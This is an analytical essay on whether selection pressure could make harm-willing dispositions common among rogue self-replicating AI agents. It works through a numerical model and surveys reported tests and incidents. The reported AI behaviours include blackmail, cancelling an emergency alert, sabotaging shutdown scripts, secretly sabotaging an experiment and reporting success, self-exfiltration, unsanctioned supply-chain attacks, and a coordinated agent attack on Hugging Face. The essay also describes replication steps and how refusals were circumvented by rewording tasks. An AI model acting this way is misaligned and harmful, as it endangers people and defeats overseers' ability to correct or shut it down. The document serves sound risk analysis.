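# Would selection make willingness to harm common among self-replicating AI agents?

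## How rare laboratory behaviour could become common among surviving copies

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, send messages and work through long tasks without a person approving each step. In laboratory tests, some agents blackmail people or sabotage a shutdown to keep running. Other tests show that agents are increasingly able to copy themselves onto new computers without human help. If agents were copying themselves outside anyone's control while people kept trying to switch them off, those willing to hurt people might survive more often and leave more copies. Behaviour that was rare in the laboratory could then become common among the survivors. Nobody has reported finding such a population, so the argument is hypothetical, and each of its steps needs its own evidence.

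In an example with invented numbers, ten of 1,000 replicating agents have a harm-willing disposition, meaning a stable tendency to coerce, sabotage or injure when that helps the agent persist or reach its goal. The other 990 are compliant and do none of this. Hosting companies and police repeatedly try to shut all of the agents down. Each attempt removes half of the compliant agents but only a fifth of the harm-willing ones, because they frighten off some of the people trying to remove them. Every survivor then makes one copy of itself.

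In each round, the compliant agents fall from 990 to 495, then double back to 990. The harm-willing agents fall from 10 to 8 in the first round, then double to 16. After five rounds there are about 105 harm-willing agents. After ten there are about 1,100, which is more than half of the population, and after fifteen they make up 92 per cent of it. The mix of agents changes, although no single agent becomes more dangerous.

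The result reverses if defenders remove more of the agents that make threats, even when the agents and their disposition stay the same. Threats attract attention, so defenders might concentrate on these agents and remove 60 per cent of them in each round instead of 20. The ten would then become four, the four would make copies and become eight, and after ten rounds about one would be left.

### The premises

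Set out in order, the argument has five premises:

1. Some of the agents that start replicating are harm-willing.
2. Their copies inherit the disposition.
3. The disposition helps an agent to survive or to copy itself.
4. The response that harm provokes costs less, in lost copies, than the harm gains.
5. Enough generations pass for the mix to shift.

Harm-willing agents come to dominate the survivors if all five conditions hold, and otherwise only by luck. None of the conditions requires an agent to value its own survival or bear people ill will. An agent counts as harm-willing whether it uses coercion to finish a task or to stay alive.

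The reasoning is a special case of a general account of selection. In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions under which a population evolves by selection. Its members must differ from one another (variation), offspring must resemble their parents in the relevant traits (heredity), and the differences must affect how many offspring each member leaves, whether through longer life or faster reproduction (differential copying). These conditions don't require genes, so people also apply them to software, and Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, could use them as the basis for a much broader argument about competition among AI systems.

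A population of AI agents has variation if it contains variants, which are groups of copies that share an inherited difference in their weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves), instructions, memory or surrounding software. Selection is the change in the variants' shares of the population that happens because some survive or copy themselves more than others. A variant's fitness is its net growth rate, which is the rate at which it makes copies minus the rate at which defenders remove them. Coercion can raise both rates, so we can learn little about fitness from evidence that a threat sometimes works unless we also count the removals it causes.

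This result depends heavily on copies inheriting their parent's willingness to harm. In the favourable version of the example, harm-willing agents lose only a fifth of their number per round, and their share climbs past half. If each new copy instead had a 1 per cent chance of being harm-willing whatever its parent was like, the share would level off at between 2 and 3 per cent. Harm-willing agents would still survive better, but most of their copies would be compliant.

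"Ten in a thousand" is also ambiguous. A laboratory typically reports a per-run rate, which is the share of test runs in which one model shows a behaviour. The argument is about a variant share, which is the share of a population that belongs to variants with a given inherited disposition. Suppose a model blackmails someone in 1 per cent of runs, and a thousand identical copies of it get loose. In any given week about ten might blackmail someone, but a different ten could do it the next week. The copies that survive are identical to the ones defenders removed, so selection can't make blackmail more common. Applying the laboratory figure to the example requires evidence that the copies differ in their disposition to blackmail, and that the difference lasts.

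### What a rogue replicator has to do

All of this assumes there are rogue replicators, AI agents that run and copy themselves without any person or organisation controlling them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced them as a distinct threat in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's subject as autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. METR argued that a misaligned agent, one whose aims depart from what its developers intended, can do only limited damage while people can easily catch it and switch it off, and that replication would raise that limit.

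Such an agent has to do four things. First, it has to obtain its model. This is trivial if the developer has published the weights for anyone to download (an open-weight model), but an agent running on a company's own servers would have to steal the weights or build a substitute. Second, it has to acquire computing power, by renting machines or taking over someone else's. Air and colleagues put the rent at $5 to $8 an hour for the two high-end processors that their largest open-weight model needed, and $1 to $2 for the single processor that sufficed for smaller ones. Third, it has to copy the weights (about 119 gigabytes for that largest model), the program that runs them, the agent software and the instructions, and then start the whole system. Fourth, it has to avoid shutdown, which is easier when there are more copies because defenders have to find every one.

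RepliBench (2025), a set of tests by Black and colleagues, covers much the same four jobs. Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 kinds of task. But RepliBench scores the jobs separately, and an agent that can do each one in isolation may still fail to combine them.

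As test results improved, developers loosened their rules on autonomous replication. Anthropic's safety policy at first treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards. The company demoted it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from the policy's thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up a release.

### Replication in the laboratory

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports a test at Fudan University in Shanghai of whether an AI agent could copy itself from start to finish. The researchers ran 32 language models in the same simple agent software and told each one, ten times, to replicate itself as a running instance on a separate virtual machine. They supplied the passkey to that machine but no instructions for making the copy. A try counted as a success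 if the new copy's model and agent program were both running and answering requests. Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once. The two best succeeded in seven of their ten tries, and a model with about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a mid-range personal computer, succeeded in three.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that their flagship models could complete only a few of the component tasks. Pan and colleagues think those evaluations failed to draw out what the models could do. That is plausible, since the models they tested themselves ranked below the flagships on public leaderboards. But they demonstrated only copying on request, onto a machine the agent already had the key to.

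They also ran some harder scenarios with one of their stronger systems, but these were single demonstrations and don't show how often the behaviour occurs. In one, the second machine had too little disk space, and the agent deleted files there to make room for its copy. Nobody lost anything, because the machine existed only for the test, but the argument depends on agents doing this kind of damage to copy themselves. In another, the researchers told the agent to prevent its process from being killed, and it set up a helper program that restarted the process when they killed it. In a third, the agent read that an upgrade would permanently shut it down, and copied itself elsewhere. Pan and colleagues call this self-exfiltration without explicit instructions, which is a generous description because they had told the agent to try to "maintain the system's persistent operation" during the upgrade.

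Air and colleagues, at the safety group Palisade Research, gave their agents no access to the server, so the agents had to break in before copying anything onto it. Over about a year of model releases, the success rate rose from 6 per cent for Claude Opus 4 to 81 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives a selection of their results. A working replica is one that answers requests on the new machine, and the percentages exclude runs in which the model refused the task.

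| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working replicas | Rate without refusals | Whose weights it copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | Qwen's |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | Qwen's |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | Qwen's |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | Qwen's |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | its own |
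| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | its own |

For an argument about selection, the last column matters more than the percentages. Claude and GPT models run on their developers' servers and can't access their own weights, so the researchers had them install the weights of Qwen, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Parent and offspring were therefore different models, and the new agent inherited no disposition from Claude's weights. The 81 per cent measures how reliably a strong agent can break into a system and set up a model there, not how often Claude can reproduce itself.

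In the most striking run, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single prompt. Each copy passed on its weights, its software and the original prompt to the next, which comes close to the inheritance that selection needs. In a separate series with the larger Qwen model, the success rate was 19 per cent on the first machine, 9 per cent on the second and 6 per cent on the third, but each machine had a different weakness, which may fully explain the decline.

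The larger Qwen model refused in 77 of its 124 first attempts and went ahead in the other 47, with the same weights each time. The researchers could often get past a refusal by describing the task differently. So in these tests the model had some chance of refusing on each run, and that chance changed with the instructions, which a copy can inherit.

In the opening example, selection happens only when somebody tries to shut agents down, so many generations could pass without making willingness to harm more common. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intruder. At an uninterrupted pace, that would allow 240 to 480 generations before anyone noticed. During that time, harm-willing and compliant agents would multiply at the same rate and their shares would not change, unless harm also helped agents copy faster.

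There are strict limits on how far these results generalise. The researchers had planted one weakness in each server, and the servers had none of the monitoring or other protection that a real company would have. They also instructed the agent to break into a named target and copy itself. Every target had processors powerful enough to run the model. Few machines on the internet do, and Air and colleagues think that finding exploitable ones is probably the main bottleneck. Palisade also published a simulator in which Opus produces 13,000 replicas in twelve hours, but it assumes an unlimited supply of targets. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that the researchers call this an upper limit rather than a realistic baseline. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into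 Another Machine*, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and pointed out that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network for each new copy is very conspicuous.

### Outside the laboratory

O'Reilly also said, in May 2026, that as far as he knew nobody had done this in the wild with a locally run language model. Nothing reported up to mid-October 2026 contradicts that. AI agents have now broken into other people's systems and broken out of confined environments, but Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes both from full escape, which he still classes as hypothetical. His running example is the attack on the AI company Hugging Face by a swarm of agents earlier in the year. A swarm that its developer can still switch off is not a population of rogue replicators.

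It is also unclear whether agents would start replicating unprompted. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), from the British government's AI Security Institute, says that success on its simplified replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025, but reports no evidence yet of a model attempting replication spontaneously. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that over half of the models they tested attempted it when they had access to a cluster of machines and came under operational pressure. The two results are compatible if the attempts depend on the situation, which is how Air and colleagues, who cite Zhang's study, interpret the evidence.

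The newest tests, from Anthropic on 12 October 2026, concern cheap household devices instead of data-centre machines. Gupta (2026) reports in *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres, Anthropic warns* that models under 30 billion parameters could do the separate steps but struggled to complete the sequence. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests with some security steps removed. Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să se copieze singură* describes an experiment on a virtual network in which a model spread a different model to all eight available machines in four of five trials. As with Claude and Qwen, the offspring was a different model from its parent.

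Anthropic expects small models to be capable of replicating on their own by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reports that Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "vendor exaggeration" in the company's warning. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the possibility was reasonable to consider but its likelihood unknown. Her position seems right. The lack of a known case is some evidence that the whole sequence is still hard in practice, but it is weaker evidence than usual because an effective replicator would be hard to find.

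People might also start a population of self-copying agents on purpose. Air and colleagues note that criminals and state-backed groups have reasons to do so, and that anyone can remove the safety training from an open-weight model by training it further. Such agents would become rogue replicators only once their owners lost control of them. By then, someone would already have chosen the first agents for their readiness to break into computers, and the share willing to coerce people could be quite different from what laboratories have measured in models as developers released them.

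## Setting a starting rate from laboratory experiments

Selection can only favour a disposition that some agents already have, so the argument depends on what share of the first replicators would be willing to cause harm. Nobody has measured this. The nearest evidence comes from tests in which researchers put a model in a difficult position and count how often it does something harmful. The results range from 0 to 96 per cent, depending on the model, the situation and the wording of the instructions, so no single figure represents them all.

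A rough estimate of the starting rate is enough. In the example with 1,000 agents, the ratio of harm-willing to compliant agents grew by a factor of 1.6 in each round. At that pace, a starting share of 10 per cent becomes a majority in five rounds, 1 per cent in ten, and 0.1 per cent in fifteen. Making the disposition ten times rarer therefore delays the majority by only about five rounds. But a share of exactly zero never grows unless a copy changes along the way, so it matters a great deal whether the true rate is small or zero, and laboratory tests are weakest at distinguishing the two.

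The number of founders also matters. If one agent in a thousand is harm-willing and a hundred agents escape, there is about a 90% chance that none of them is harm-willing.

### Blackmail and the cancelled alert

Anthropic's agentic misalignment study, published in June 2025, tested 16 models from several developers as office assistants in fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model is instructed to pursue a goal, such as serving American interests, and can read and send company email. It learns from the emails that an executive named Kyle is about to decommission it and that he is having an affair. Although nobody suggests blackmail, Claude Opus 4 resorted to it in up to 96 per cent of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, did so in 79 per cent.

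In a harsher scenario, the executive was in a server room where he would die without help. An automatic alert was on its way to the emergency services, and the model could cancel it. Most of the models were willing to do so.

The researchers designed these situations to leave models few options. Fortune (2025) quotes them as saying that they forced models into "binary choices between failure and harm" and that real deployments usually offer other options. The 96 per cent figure therefore describes what Opus 4 did when it had few alternatives. To predict how an agent at large would behave, we would also need to know how often it faces such situations. Rogue replicators would constantly face attempts to delete them, which makes the figure more relevant to them than to an office assistant, but they would much less often come across a compromising secret about the person trying to delete them.

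In a further experiment, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test before it acted. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it said it believed the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was in a test. The Jerusalem Post describes the same pattern. The difference could mean that tests understate the danger because models behave better when they suspect they are being tested. But the researchers sorted the runs by what the model said and did not control what it believed. The model might also have been more likely to believe the scenario in runs where it was already likely to choose blackmail.

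### Tests of resistance to shutdown

Palisade Research, which also ran the break-in-and-copy tests, ran a simpler experiment in 2025. A model working through a series of maths problems came across a notice that its computer would shut down before it had finished. It could allow the shutdown, or disable the shutdown script and carry on. In early tests, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs when its instructions told it to allow the shutdown, and in 79 of 100 when they did not.

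Palisade later extended the work to 13 models, and counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer the remaining questions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a philosophical review of the evidence, highlights xAI's Grok 4, which still avoided shutdown in 67 per cent of runs after Palisade clarified that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. The rate fell to 2 per cent when Palisade wrote that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction". The review suggests that most of the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

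The fall from 67 to 2 per cent suggests that Grok 4 was mostly resolving a conflict between two instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, in favour of the problems. If it had been acting to preserve itself, the wording of the shutdown instruction should have made little difference. This is reassuring about a deployed product, whose developer can write the clearest possible instruction, but less so about a rogue replicator, which would carry whatever instructions its last operator or its parent gave it. Those might not mention shutdown, or might tell the agent to avoid it.

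### Rates after further training

The 2025 figures for the original blackmail test are out of date for at least one developer. Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in late 2025, has blackmailed anyone in that test.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, the long technical version of Anthropic's account, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace the behaviour to the model's training. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat without tools. When the model worked as an agent in a dramatic situation, it fell back on its original training text, which includes a lot of science fiction about treacherous computers. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant turning down very similar temptations. Its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime) fell only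 from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A far smaller set of conversations, in which the model advises a human user who faces a dilemma, worked just as well.

How far we can rely on a low score depends on how the model was trained. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released Claude models that Anthropic trained on scenarios built like the test. After that training, Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed almost nobody, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those it was trained on. Kutasov and colleagues warn that a score of 0 per cent on their current tests does not guarantee safety in other situations.

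Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for other situations in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. In one of their scenarios, an agent works on an AI research project and has objected, without success, to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to say that it withdraws its consent. They ran the scenario 20 times on each of twelve models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs, secretly in 11 of them. In one run, it replaced the experiment's data with zeros and then reported that everything had gone to plan. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, interfered secretly once. The other ten models never interfered secretly in their 200 combined runs.

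Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the experiment in 13 of 20 runs and told the team that it had done so. Even Opus 4.7, the most restrained of the Claude models, did this twice. Counting open interference as sabotage would raise the rate for Opus 4.6 from 0 to 65 per cent, but whether it should count is debatable. An agent that openly pauses an experiment overrides the people in charge, but also gives them the chance to reverse the decision.

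Finding no cases in a test of this size is weak evidence that a model never sabotages. A model that sabotaged 14 per cent of the time would still show no sabotage in about one in twenty sets of 20 runs. Researchers would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case of a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand runs. Lynch and colleagues also searched for scenarios that would produce failures, and they refined this one mainly against Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's high score may partly reflect that search, and a low score may only mean that nobody has yet found the situation in which a model fails.

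### Harm done to finish a task

In all of these tests, somebody threatened the model, overruled it or tried to stop it. The most serious results of 2026 come from agents that attacked outsiders to get a difficult job done, although nobody was threatening them.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) found the first of these by accident. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs, across seven models, of a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In 10 of those runs, the agent took unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 19 in total. The worst was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people will install. The agent researched the maintainers of a public project, then posed as several invented people to press a maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

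Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, accounted for 17 of the actions, and a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two. The actions occurred in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21 per cent), 1 of 35 Sol runs, and none of the 44 runs of the other five models. The 9 Mythos 5 runs are not independent, because one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them.

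AISI had deliberately switched off the developers' cyber classifiers (separate filters that block dangerous activity) and left the internet connected. According to OpenAI, the instructions named several systems as out of bounds but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to believe there was no legitimate solution. AISI doesn't think this fully explains what happened, because some agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

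AISI then deliberately tested for the same conduct, in a simulation and again with the classifiers off, and published its findings in September. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, Sol in 6.3 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

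OpenAI reported the opposite ranking when it launched Astra. Using what it learned from the Hugging Face attack, it had built a test of whether models go beyond their authorised targets when a task is difficult or impossible. With production safeguards off, Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases and Astra in none. Socket complains in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the launch announcement left out the independent findings, although OpenAI's system card, the technical document published with the model, includes some of them.

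A fourth measurement comes from AISI's hacking evaluations in July, in which AISI counted any attempt at an out-of-scope or forbidden action as cheating. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested cheated at least some of the time. Sol's rate differs widely across the four tests.

| Test | What counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, hard or impossible tasks | Going beyond the authorised target | 48% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |
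| AISI, hacking evaluations | Attempting an out-of-scope or forbidden action | 12.6% | Claude Mythos Preview: 7.8% |
| AISI, simulated internet | Completing a supply-chain attack | 6.3% | GPT-6 Astra: 29.2% |
| AISI, live internet | Any unsanctioned action | 3% (1 of 35) | Mythos 5: 21% (9 of 43) |

The four tests count different things, so some disagreement is expected. But differences in definition alone are unlikely to explain the reversal between Sol and Astra. OpenAI's test resembles the incident that prompted it, and a model can learn to avoid one kind of trespass while remaining willing to commit another. Whatever the cause, a starting rate for Astra based on OpenAI's figure would have been zero.

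All of these rates come from tests without the safeguards that commercial products have, so they are a poor guide to how those products behave. They are a better guide to rogue replicators than rates measured with the safeguards on, because classifiers run alongside the model on the developer's servers. A copy of the weights on a stolen machine would have only its own training to restrain it.

### Survival as a goal and as a means

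*More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) calls the AISI incident "genie behavior", meaning that an agent fulfills a request by means that nobody wanted. AISI gives a similar explanation, that the agent was trying to solve the exercise and deception was a by-product.

Much of what looks like self-preservation has the same structure. Kutasov and colleagues reproduce the reasoning of a model that decided to blackmail Kyle. Its goal was to serve American interests, and it concluded that it had to act because decommissioning would end its ability to do so. Gemini's secret sabotage fits neither description neatly, because Gemini was not under threat and was disobeying its assigned task on behalf of a principle.

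There are few clear cases of a model protecting itself for its own sake. The best one in the 2026 work is a single transcript from Lynch and colleagues. Gemini was running in OpenClaw, agent software that gives a model broad permissions, with instructions to comply gracefully if the operator shut it down. When told to wind up its work, it began with "First, I need to back myself up", copied its memory files to a public site and posted a request for readers to make more copies. When the operator objected, it took down the request and made a secret copy. This is the closest example in these studies to what a replicator would have to do, but Lynch and colleagues give no rate for it, so it shows only that the behaviour can occur.

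That scenario is based on a real event. An OpenClaw agent offered code to a volunteer-run software project, and a maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on him to coerce him into changing his mind. This was coercion to further a task, and it happened outside a laboratory, but calculating a rate would require knowing how many other agents were rejected and moved on.

The two motives lead to harm in different situations. An agent that harms people only to finish a task will leave them alone when the task is easy or can be done without involving them. An agent that protects itself has a reason to harm people whenever somebody tries to remove it. This distinction disappears in a rogue replicator that inherits instructions to keep running and spread, because survival is its task. Task-driven harm is therefore relevant to the starting rate, and the 2026 evidence is strongest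 for this kind of harm.

In another scenario from Lynch and colleagues, a company founder asks the agent to help him hide a suspicious payment, and DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs. That is a serious failing, but the model was doing what its user asked, so the result doesn't show what it would do to people who tried to switch it off.

### Do the tests measure a disposition?

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argue that researchers in both fields read human traits into their subjects, relied on anecdotes and did not set out a clear theory to test.

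The complaint about human traits matters least here because selection acts on what agents do, including any threats they send while acting out a story.

The complaint about method is more serious. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, who work at AISI, as Summerfield does, set out to answer it in *Propensity Inference* (2026), a pre-registered study of 23 models in 11 test environments, with more than 600,000 samples. They typically saw no misbehaviour in the first versions of their environments, and had to modify them until some appeared. They believe this is common practice, and explain how it can mislead. Suppose a researcher builds a scenario that includes a threat to the model, adjusts it until the model misbehaves, and then removes the threat. Misbehaviour will probably fall, because almost any change to a finely tuned scenario makes it less effective at producing misbehaviour. The fall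 would not show that the model had been defending itself. To avoid this problem, they tried out their adjustments on randomly chosen models and randomly chosen versions of each scenario.

They then varied twelve features of the environments independently. Six were strategic features that should matter to an agent pursuing a goal, such as a threat of replacement or a conflict between its goals and those of the humans. The other six, such as the date or the amount of irrelevant text, should not matter to such an agent, although this group also included explicit instructions about how to behave. The two groups explained the behaviour about equally well. The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, putting that goal in conflict with people, telling it to avoid actions that humans would disapprove of, and telling it how independently to act; threatening the model itself had a smaller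 effect.

So the models respond to incentives, but they respond as much to things that a single-minded schemer would ignore. This supports the objection that the results are sensitive to the prompt, but the measured effects can also be used to adjust a laboratory rate for different conditions. Järviniemi and colleagues measure each effect as a change in the odds, which is the number of runs with the behaviour for every run without it. A feature that doubles the odds raises a rate of 1 per cent to about 2, and a rate of 33 per cent to about 50. If the effects combine as their statistical model assumes, someone who starts from 0.1 per cent and thinks that operating as a rogue agent adds three such features would arrive at about 0.8 per cent. The features and their strengths in this example are invented, but people using the method at least have to explain why a rate should be higher or lower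 outside the laboratory.

Lynch and colleagues ran a cleaner controlled test. They asked models to judge whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions, using transcripts in which the other AI had refused on ethical grounds. When the prompt said that the truthful label would be used to train away such refusals, Claude Mythos Preview gave a false label in 85.6 per cent of cases. When the prompt said that the false label would be used that way, it did so in 16.7 per cent. The transcripts were the same both times, so the model was evidently responding to the consequences. The wording also had a large effect. Under a stricter definition of compliance, the 85.6 per cent fell to 6.7 per cent, mostly because the model declined to give a label.

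The models may also have been role-playing. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude took the blackmail prompt for the opening of a dramatic story and continued it. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This may be a reason to discount some of the 2025 results for office assistants that their developers named and trained. But a copy running under a new name, with new instructions, is in the situation where the model behaved worse.

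Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably in a test, could push the rates either way. A model might behave well because it is being examined, or it might feel free to misbehave because nothing is real. Anthropic researchers found some evidence for the first effect. When they suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in a test, its blackmail rate rose from 0 to about 7 per cent. This is better evidence than the 2025 comparison because the researchers changed the awareness themselves, and it casts doubt on every other reported rate of zero. Gemini secretly sabotaged the research project in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a possible test and in 4 of the 8 in which it did not, but there were too few runs to tell whether the two rates really differ. AISI names awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its September results. In the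 live-internet runs the targets were real, but AISI can't say how far Mythos 5 understood that.

### Three starting values

The best starting rates would come from the models most likely to escape first. Those are probably open-weight models, since they don't have to steal their own weights. There is much less evidence about them than about Claude or GPT, and Claude's rates of zero can't be assumed to apply to them. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 produced one case of secret sabotage in a combined 40 runs, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from well under 1 per cent to more than 10 per cent.

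The low value is 0.1 per cent, which reflects the improvement in training but stays above zero because a few hundred runs without a failure don't establish that the true rate is zero. The middle value is 5 per cent, slightly below several similar results: about 7 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 with its awareness of the test suppressed, 6.3 per cent for Sol in simulation, and 8 per cent of AISI's live-internet runs across all models. The lower figure seems fair because the researchers were looking for failures or set unusually hard tasks. The high value, 30 per cent, is based on Astra's results in AISI's simulation.

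The 96 per cent from 2025 is a poor candidate even for the high value, because it comes from one scenario that gave the model few other options, and Anthropic has since replaced that model. A criminal who stripped out the safety training and told the agents to threaten people could start with a share close to 100 per cent. Willingness to harm would then be common from the start, without any selection.

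All three values are judgements. They also come from using a per-run rate as the share of variants, which is valid only if the copies differ from one another in lasting ways.

| Starting value | Closest evidence | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Low: 0.1% | No blackmail by Claude models since Haiku 4.5; no secret sabotage by ten models in 200 runs | The first replicators have had safety training as good as the best of 2026, and it still works under new instructions, outside the laboratory and when no test is suspected |
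| Middle: 5% | Sonnet 4.5 with test awareness suppressed (about 7%); Sol in simulation (6.3%); AISI's live-internet runs (8%) | Safety training holds in most situations but fails in some that a hunted agent would regularly meet, and no outside filter is running |
| High: 30% | Astra in simulation (29.2%); Mythos 5 on the live internet (21%) | The first replicators are strong models that pursue difficult goals persistently, or people have weakened their safety training, and they often face obstacles that harm would remove |

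## Checking what copies inherit and how they differ

Suppose a model acts harmfully 5 per cent of the time when somebody tries to remove it. A thousand escaped copies might all share that tendency, or 50 of them might always act harmfully and the other 950 never. Random sampling would give the same 5 per cent for either population, but selection can act only on the second, because its copies differ in how likely they are to act harmfully.

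The removal rates from the opening example (half of the agents that comply, a fifth of those that act harmfully) show why. In both populations, 50 agents act harmfully in the first round and 40 of them survive, along with 475 of the 950 that comply. If the copies are identical, the 40 pass on the same 5 per cent chance of acting harmfully as the 475 do, so the rate is still 5 per cent after ten rounds. In the divided population, it has reached 85 per cent by then.

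Real populations would probably fall in between. Suppose half of the copies act harmfully in 2 per cent of confrontations and half in 8 per cent. The more harmful half survives only slightly more often (52.4 per cent against 50.6), because the two halves behave the same way in most confrontations. The average rate of harmful action rises slowly, and it can't pass 8 per cent unless a new variant appears.

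| | Identical copies | Half at 2%, half at 8% | 50 always, 950 never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful acts in the first round, per 1,000 agents | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Chance that an agent which has just acted harmfully would do so next time | 5% | 6.8% | 100% |
| Rate of harm after ten rounds | 5% | 5.5% | 85% |

Researchers would have to test the same copy repeatedly, and then its offspring, to tell these populations apart. The laboratory studies mostly ran one model many times, which is closest to the first column.

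Harm can also become common without any selection. An agent with a 5 per cent chance of acting harmfully in each of 50 independent confrontations has a 92 per cent chance of doing so at least once (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). At the same 5 per cent rate, a thousand identical copies that each face one confrontation a week would cause about 50 harmful acts a week, and 2,000 copies would cause about 100. The number of incidents would double although the agents had not changed. Evidence of selection would have to show a rise in the rate of harm per confrontation among descendants facing the same conditions as their ancestors.

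The 92 per cent also depends on the confrontations being independent, and copies that read the same messages may well act alike.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets can't be broken that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but some discovered they could leave messages in a shared software store.

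METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) uses the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct what followed. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had concluded that their exercise was impossible and were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. On 11 July, one of them found a way to read files on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part in the attack, most of them hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

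Seven hundred of the 1,200 agents joined the attack. Timing, rather than willingness to harm, probably explains most of the split between them and the other 500. METR identified 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90 per cent of them quickly joined it. Many of the 500 that took no part had probably stopped running by then.

Most of the agents, but not all, shared a model. METR attributes about 95 per cent of the attackers to one internal research model and about 5 per cent to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also names the internal model as the main driver, and describes it as comparable in scale to Sol. OpenAI gave METR the transcripts that a simple search had linked to the board, 1,074 from the internal model and 122 from Sol. Together, these figures imply that roughly 60 per cent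 of the internal model's agents joined the attack, against 30 per cent of Sol's. METR doesn't make this comparison, and the Sol agents may have been running at other times. If the gap is real, copies would inherit this kind of difference.

Agents that probably had the same weights also behaved differently. One decided that the activity was malicious and did not take part. Another kept using stolen credentials but refrained from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset from a hijacked account, because it considered this social engineering. Its name on the board matches that of the agent that first found a way into Hugging Face, so the same agent could object to one kind of harm and take the lead in another.

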